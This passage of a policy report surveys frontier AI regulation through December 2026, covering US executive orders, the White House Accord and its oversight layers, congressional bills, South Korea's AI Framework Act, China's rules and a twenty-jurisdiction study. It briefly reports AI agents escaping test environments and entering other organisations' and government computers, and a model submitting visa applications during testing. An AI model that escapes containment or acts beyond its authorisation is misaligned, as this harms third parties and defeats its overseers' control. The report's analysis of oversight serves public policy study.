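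Without a standard, the laws can also reward vagueness. A company risks a penalty if it promises to pause at a certain test score and then carries on, but it risks almost nothing if it promises to "consider appropriate measures." SaferAI had found many frameworks full of such phrases before any of these laws took effect. Illinois's audits will not fully solve this, because the auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

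For that reason, the industry group CCIA was only partly right when it argued that compulsory audits would add costs without making models safer. An auditor with access to unredacted documents could discover that a company had skipped tests it claimed to have run, which nobody outside the company can easily do now.

Singer and colleagues defend the lack of a fixed standard as a response to uncertainty. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. A disclosure law lets the government collect evidence while companies try different methods. This was a good argument in September 2025, when officials knew little about how developers managed these risks. It is now a weaker reason to stop at disclosure, because Singer and colleagues themselves note that once-hypothetical dangers, such as models breaking into outside databases,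 have happened.

Bonta evidently wants to go further than the law he enforces. At the start of December 2026, he and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and impose "speed limits" on it, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The legislature has not yet voted on the bill.

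## US federal policy since 2025: voluntary testing, an accord and blocked bills

By December 2026, Congress had still not required frontier developers to do anything about catastrophic risk, and President Trump still opposed new regulation. In 2025 his administration mostly wanted to remove rules that might slow American companies down, but by the autumn of 2026 it was asking those companies to hire safety auditors and report models that misbehaved.

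### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months after Trump asked for one. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, lists the plan's main areas as deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls, and its goal as American dominance in AI.

The plan also continued some of the Biden administration's work on dangerous capabilities. It recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It also called for a rule that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for proper enforcement of that rule.

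These were recommendations to federal agencies. A developer that ignored the whole plan would have broken no law.

### The campaign against state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Three weeks later the Action Plan recommended a milder measure, that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding.

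Trump went further in December 2025 with an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It had three main parts:

- The attorney general had to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the most burdensome state laws, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a law that would let Congress preempt state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

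An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier AI. It could argue instead that state rules place too heavy a burden on trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

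The order also did not stop other states. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law three months later, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

The White House (2026) proposed a legislative framework that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but Congress did not enact it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Trahan's revised version, the FRONTIER Act, does not preempt stronger state laws.

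The proposals had shrunk from ten years to three to nothing in about eighteen months. Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that one national rule would be simpler than fifty. But the ten-year ban was easy to oppose because it would have removed the states' rules without putting a federal one in their place. A bill that replaced weaker state duties with a strong federal duty would be fairer.

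### CAISI's testing agreements

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI assess early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under Biden. Trump's technology advisers had become worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills.

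The agreements gave officials access to a much wider range of frontier models than the two signed in 2024, but no power to veto releases. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public. CAISI's position is much like that of Britain's AISI, which can warn a developer but cannot require it to delay a release.

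### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, after abandoning a planned signing on 21 May. In the days before, his adviser David Sacks had written that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), similarly begins by praising the refusal to "stifle" innovation, then acknowledges that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations".

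The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber tasks. They also choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that score. The director of the NSA decides.
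3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company, for example, might get the model early so that it could find and fix flaws in its own software.

Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

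Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalty for companies that refuse to take part in the voluntary process. But they warn that these companies might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or early access as a trusted partner. They also think the process could become the foundation for stricter federal oversight.

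Biden's order selected models by training compute, whereas Trump's selects them by what they can do. Capability is a better guide to danger, but it cannot be measured until the model exists.

The benchmark also covers only one danger, hacking. A model that is mediocre at hacking but can guide a novice through making a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for that danger under its separate agreements, but again only with the developer's permission.

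Other parts of the order have legal force, though not over developers as such. Agencies had to strengthen their own cyber defences within 30 days, and the attorney general had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions rely on existing criminal laws, which generally require intent and so would be hard to use against a company whose AI agent broke into a system without anyone telling it to.

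### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

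The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If they were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which skills worried the NSA most. But the government could have published the procedure without revealing the tests. Smaller developers in particular need to know how to take part and how officials choose trusted partners.

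Critics called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). They feared that officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. Trahan argued that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

The critics are wrong about the law, because a developer can release a model without anyone's permission, but they may be partly right about what happens in practice. British officials worked with the US government as well as the labs to keep their early access to new models, which suggests that the US government has some informal influence over who sees them first. Outsiders cannot tell how far that influence goes without the text of the framework.

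### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading developers escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, including some government computers. The federal government responded with an agreement, a task force and a demand for incident reports.

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later reports list Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

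On the same day, Trump signed another order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The "super intelligence" in the accord's title therefore means AI in general, not specifically AI that surpasses humans.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have four layers of oversight:

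1. **Controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls work.
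4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and copies files from a university. The monitoring system should detect this, the internal team should find out why the test environment failed, and the auditor should check the repair. The directors should ask why it happened and whether it could happen again. If all four layers work, the company will probably be safer, but the accord does not require anyone to tell the university or the government about the incident.

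Banks manage risk in a similar way, with internal controls and checks, outside auditors and a board committee. But government examiners can also inspect a bank and punish it if its controls fail, and the accord has no such examiner.

All six companies had promised in the Seoul commitments to hold back a model that is too dangerous, but none of the accord's four layers includes that promise. A board committee must make sure that the company deals with problems, but it could decide that releasing the model with an extra filter is enough.

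Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Unlike a constitution, the accord is not enforceable in court. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

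The signatories agreed that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

The accord has the advantage of speed over a statute. Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028, and Congress had not agreed on a bill. If all six companies hire competent auditors and give them proper access, outsiders will be checking each company's controls about a year before Illinois requires it.

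### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead federal work on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency.

The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

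The warning is stern, but a White House task force has no statutory power of its own to punish a company. Biden's survey of AI developers was enforceable with criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act. Unless an agency uses a similar power, a company that hides an incident is more likely to get an angry phone call or lose a contract than to be prosecuted.

The Federal Trade Commission could also hold companies to the accord, because it can act against those that deceive consumers. If a company advertised that it complied with the accord but had never hired an auditor, the agency might have a case. A case over a promise made only to the president would be harder to bring.

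The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period of work that should end around 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". These are close to the dangers Sunak described in 2023, including loss of control, which the June order had not mentioned.

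The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to these deadlines with the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
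| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has announced a plan or hired an auditor, but not whether the work is any good. Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could hire one in December 2026, receive its first report in 2028 and still have kept its word. The companies and the government had also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

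The table applies the five conditions for a binding obligation to the main federal measures of 2026.

| Measure | Duty-holder | Specific duty | Authority | Consequence | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Companies that agreed to testing | Share early versions of models | None that can compel access | None | As voluntary agreements |
| Access process, June order | None; developers may join | None | None over developers that stay out | No penalty | As a voluntary process |
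| Accord, September, with December deadlines | Six signatories | Partly: hire auditors, but choose the standards | None | None | As a voluntary promise |
| Demand for incident reports, October | AI companies | Report incidents | Task force without statutory powers | None of its own | As a demand without statutory force |

None of them meets all five. The federal government legally required less of developers in 2026 than in January 2024, when they had to answer Biden's survey, but it asked them to do much more voluntarily.

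### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Senators had spent part of September trying to write an AI safety law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described their bill as the most likely route to action that year but reported disputes over how far it should go. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a different bill, which they had written themselves (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of the accord and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the November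 elections.

That day, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a bill pass immediately if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which stopped the bill. The Senate did not vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's report on the day's events lists three further duties for frontier developers:

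- They would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

The 45 days in Warner's bill are less of a change from the June order than they appear. If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have the model from 30 January under the June order. If "release" in the bill meant the public launch, the board would need access by 15 February, about two weeks later. The bill's main advantage was that the developer could not refuse access.

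The incident rules in Warner's bill were looser than New York's, which will allow at most 72 hours for any report. The bill would still have covered more events than the state laws if its definition of an incident included break-ins that hurt nobody, which those laws mostly leave out.

Warner said he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible and would leave questions such as employment and liability for later. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, thought the companies' financial incentives would lead them to break voluntary promises. He asked whether firms heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves when they could be raising their share price. According to Basu's account of a Reuters report, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

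Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He gave several reasons for blocking Warner's:

- **Power.** The bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges".
- **State laws.** A federal standard should also deal with the growing patchwork of state rules.
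- **China.** The United States is in an economic and ideological race that it needs to win.
- **Haste.** Congress should not legislate on AI quickly or without both parties.

The objection about power deserves the most attention. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February showed that an administration can quarrel with a company over matters other than safety. A board inside that administration could delay one company's model and approve a rival's with little scrutiny. Court review would help, but judges cannot test a model themselves, and a trial would rarely finish within 45 days. An independent board whose members serve fixed terms would be a more practical protection.

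The argument about China is weaker against this bill than it would be against a system that let officials hold a model indefinitely. A company that already lets CAISI test its models would lose little time, and it could run its own final tests during the same 45 days. A federal law could also reduce the patchwork problem even without preemption, because the state laws can accept a federal standard for some of their duties.

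Cruz was right about the procedure, since the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have skipped committee hearings and amendments. But that is a reason to hold hearings quickly, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, did not promise to do so. After lunch with Trump and the technology executives, he said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate.

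Republicans did not all agree. Citing national security, Hawley wrote that day in favour of mandatory testing before deployment. He also planned a bill to make AI companies liable for harm. Thom Tillis suggested a compromise in which companies would propose rules they could accept, backed by some form of certification. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

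### The bills after the November elections

By early December, members of Congress had proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

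Amodei had outlined his own plan in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants the government to be able to block risky training.

| Proposal | Main duties | Who enforces or tests | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | 45-day access, safety plans, incident reports | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards, but no reported veto over releases |
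| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Commerce regulator, using independent verifiers | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation and approval before release | Commerce regulator, using independent verifiers | Yes; no release without a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meet government safety standards before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, including emergency orders to halt |
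| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs | Government | Yes, including risky training |

The FRONTIER Act gives companies the most freedom, but if a regulator can block a dangerous model and no binding standard defines "dangerous", companies cannot know in advance what they have to achieve. The regulator might also struggle to defend its decision in court.

The MONITOR Act would avoid this by requiring approval for every advanced model. Under such a licensing system, a model stays off the market until officials act, whereas the June order and the EU's rules let it go on sale if they do nothing. Licensing protects the public better when the regulator is slow or short of staff, but it also makes delay much more expensive for companies. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which is close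 to the critics' complaint about the August framework. But Trump's order expressly denies officials the power the bill would give them.

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope. Its tests would apply before a company used a model internally, so a developer could not avoid them by keeping its most capable model unreleased. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues argue that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which models build better models without people directing the work.

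To address the same danger, Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. That risk is real, since a large firm can more easily pay for lawyers and evaluators than a new one can. But a rule that applied only to frontier models would mostly affect companies that already spend enormous sums on training. A better test of Sacks's charge would be details such as whether a small company pays the same fees as Anthropic.

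The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is how slowly it would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every five months. If that pace continued, task length would grow about twelvefold before the main rules applied.

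None of these bills was law in early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will then control Congress. That should make hearings and votes easier to get, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Republican votes will therefore still matter, and so far Maloy is the only Republican who has backed one of the three stronger bills.

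Public opinion may help the sponsors. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). "Guardrails" could mean anything from a reporting rule to the pause on advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, told Newsweek that both parties seemed to support safety requirements, possibly independent testing and public reports on safety frameworks and incidents. Such a law would be closer to Illinois's than to any of the three bills.

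## South Korea, China and other countries

South Korea has placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, which the US Congress has not done. China reviews AI services before the public can use them, but it mainly checks the content they produce. Most other governments outside Europe and the United States have published guidance or drafted bills.

### South Korea's AI Framework Act

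South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The EU's and California's rules already applied, so the claim is true only in the sense that no other national government had written such duties itself.

The duties are in Article 32. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a filing from a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out three conditions that an AI system must meet before they apply:

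1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total.
2. It uses state-of-the-art technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The company responsible must then identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

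The threshold comes from the act's enforcement decree, which the president signed the day before the act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The ministry considered American rules when it chose the figure, which first appeared in Biden's executive order.

The Korean rules cover fewer models than the European ones because a system must meet all three conditions. A model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside Article 32. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold could still argue that it is a generation old and no longer state of the art.

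By July 2026 no company based in South Korea had trained a general-purpose model that large, according to the estimates used in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), so for now the duties probably fall almost entirely on foreign developers. The act requires a large foreign company with no office in the country to appoint a local representative, whom the ministry can contact. A company counts as large if it meets any one of three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in South Korea (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

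Schwab and colleagues found that the act does not name any catastrophic danger, such as CBRN weapons or loss of control. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would have to address that ability because it threatens lives, but the act doesn't require the developer to test for it.

### A small fine and a grace period

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can investigate a company and order it to suspend or correct what it is doing. No official has that much power under the California, New York or Illinois laws. The act's weakness is its fine, which is capped at 30 million won (about $20,000). A company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only after it ignores an order from the minister. California's maximum fine is about fifty times higher, and even that is small for a frontier developer.

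The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

On paper, the safety duties meet all five conditions for a binding obligation. The minister can already enforce them, unlike the European Commission before August 2026, but has chosen not to in ordinary cases. Until the grace period ends, a developer that skips its risk assessment will probably face no penalty unless someone is hurt.

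### The dispute over incident reports

Neither the act nor the decree tells developers when to report a serious incident. The ministry tried to fill this gap with a draft notice, a binding rule that sets out how to comply with Article 32, on which BSA commented in August 2026. A company would have to:

- report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it
- describe its first response within seven days of that report
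- explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days of the first report.

BSA asked the ministry to wait. A working group has been reviewing the act since March 2026, and BSA expects it to consider whether training compute is still the right measure. If the measure changes, companies might have to rebuild their reporting systems. That cost would be fairly small for firms that train models on this scale, and waiting would leave them with no clear duty to report.

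BSA's complaint about definitions is stronger. The draft counts harm to "fundamental rights" as an incident, and in the Korean constitution these include equality, privacy and the choice of an occupation. A company might have to report a chatbot's inaccurate answer about someone. BSA warns that officials could struggle to find the dangerous cases among the trivial ones, and that companies might assess fewer risks to have less to report. BSA would prefer a list of specific harms, such as death or serious injury, as in European and Californian law. But such lists can miss an attack that injures nobody, like the one on Hugging Face.

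BSA also objects to the rule for companies that modify someone else's model. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another company adds 3 × 10²⁵ through further training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The second company could then take on every duty under Article 32, including assessing risks from training it never saw, while the original developer would have none. This is a flaw in the draft, though few companies can afford to modify a model on that scale.

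### Pressure for and against stricter rules

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, South Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the government designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

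South Korea's government does not want to slow AI development. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that slowing down was a different matter for a country still catching up than for a leading one, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. He wanted to accelerate research and industrial use while having brakes that worked.

His ministry's budget plan for 2027 allocates over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won, about $20 million, to safety and trust, 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Computer chips cost much more than safety researchers, so the ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety. Still, $20 million is not much for a ministry that has to judge risk assessments from the world's largest AI developers.

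### China's warnings and China's law

China has its own frontier AI developers, and its official warnings have become more explicit since Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

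China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

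None of these warnings places a legal duty on a developer. Zhang and colleagues review the main Chinese texts, and the table sorts them by legal force and subject.

| Text | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | Content, discrimination, individual rights |
| Basic security requirements, April 2025 | Recommended standard | 31 risks, including content, discrimination and reliability |
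| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | Guidance | Many risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Security incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Binding | Cybersecurity, with a new passage on AI risks |

Under the Interim Measures, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before launching a public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In this respect, the measures are stricter than any Western law on frontier models.

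But the assessment is mainly about content. The provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", doesn't discriminate, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A regulator could keep a chatbot off the market because of its political answers, though the rules don't specifically require testing whether it could help a novice make a pathogen or would resist being shut down.

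The two kinds of duty overlap a little. A filter that blocks forbidden political content can also block instructions for making a weapon, and officials who already review models could add new tests. Content rules do much less to prevent loss of control, because an agent can copy itself to another server without producing any forbidden content. The Interim Measures also cover only services for the public, so a developer could keep a dangerous model for internal use without registering it.

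China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. These additions mostly describe what the state will do. They don't give developers a threshold for dangerous capabilities or a specific test to run.

Chinese companies have promised more than the law requires. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to test models for safety before release. A new version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills, but it did not publish the results.

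Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers write and maintain safety frameworks. They argue that both measures would fit into the first two stages of China's existing emergency system, prevention and early warning. The proposal is practical because China already has a regulator that examines models before release and would mostly need to change what it examines.

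A new law might require developers to test for the dangers described in *Qiushi*. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, but it did not settle whether developers would have to run such tests.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues looked for binding rules in the EU and 19 other places, including South Korea, Brazil, Japan, India, Kenya and the UK. They call these "middle powers", places that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer of their own. The study therefore leaves out the United States and China.

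Five researchers searched laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They included a text if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such systems. Any provision on loss of control or on help with CBRN weapons qualified automatically. The researchers recorded each relevant section under one or more of four headings: assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning or monitoring certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also noted each section's legal force and who had to comply, and recorded when a full search found nothing.

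They found 382 provisions in 101 texts, but only 85 (22%) were legally binding. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on assessing systemic risk, but only four had made any of them legally binding.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions on assessing systemic risk | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | AI companies, including developers |
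| Brazil | 3 | Courts that use AI, and distributors of AI-generated campaign material |
| EU | 1 | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Australia | 1 | Suppliers of certain internet services |

So only the EU and South Korea have binding duties of this kind that apply to the companies building the models. Schwab and colleagues found that the EU was the only place in the sample where developers had a binding duty, already in force, to report serious AI incidents.

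Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act against a developer whose model fails. Britain's AISI is typical in that it can test models but has no power to act on the results.

Rules on how people use AI apply only after a model is released, so they do nothing about an agent that escapes during a test abroad. Countries without frontier developers may still be right to concentrate on such rules, because a bank regulator can control a local bank's chatbot more easily than a laboratory in California. Anton Leicht, a critic whom the study discusses, argues that these countries' attempts to constrain frontier developers were never likely to achieve much and are now counterproductive.

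### What the coding can miss

The totals count the sections of legal text that deal with a subject, so South Korea's five provisions are not five times as strong as the EU's one. The categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well. The researchers left out defence and national security law, which may contain some rules on CBRN weapons.

South Korea is the most important case outside the EU and one of the hardest to classify. Nobody on the study's team read Korean well, so they relied on checked AI-assisted translations and a local expert. The study is also inconsistent about the country. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean act as such a requirement. The abstract is probably right, because the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026)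 translates that article's title as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests help for companies that want a certificate rather than an obligation to get one.

More generally, the study is limited because it records what a text requires but not whether anyone obeys it. Requirements and compliance can differ widely, as Brazil and Japan show.

### Brazil and Japan

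Brazil has 18 binding provisions, more than anywhere else in the study except the EU. They come from criminal, electoral and court rules. If a generative AI tool causes harm in a Brazilian court, for example, the court must report it within 72 hours, but the company that built the model has no such duty. A general AI bill introduced in 2023 would require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it was still in committee at the end of July 2026. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had also drafted duties for developers but had not passed them.

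Japan had no binding provisions in the study at that date, but its guidance carries more weight than its legal form suggests. An expert interviewed for the study said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The government also uses its purchasing power. Under a 2026 guideline, a company that sells generative AI to the government must complete check sheets showing that the system has been tested, and must test it again after a major update.

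A Japanese ministry can therefore get a company to comply without a statute, as long as the company wants the ministry's business or goodwill. An American developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government has much less reason to comply, and the ministry could not threaten it with a fine.

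## Which concerns gained enforceable duties by December 2026

Most laws on frontier AI cover several dangers at once, so no single law shows how well governments have dealt with one danger, such as model theft. The table therefore sorts the duties in force in early December 2026 by danger. For each danger, it lists the strongest duty anywhere that meets the five conditions for a binding obligation. Duties to withdraw or change a model rank highest, followed by duties to test it and then duties to publish information. Within each kind, duties with larger penalties rank higher.

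| Concern | Strongest duty in force | Kind | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Used? |
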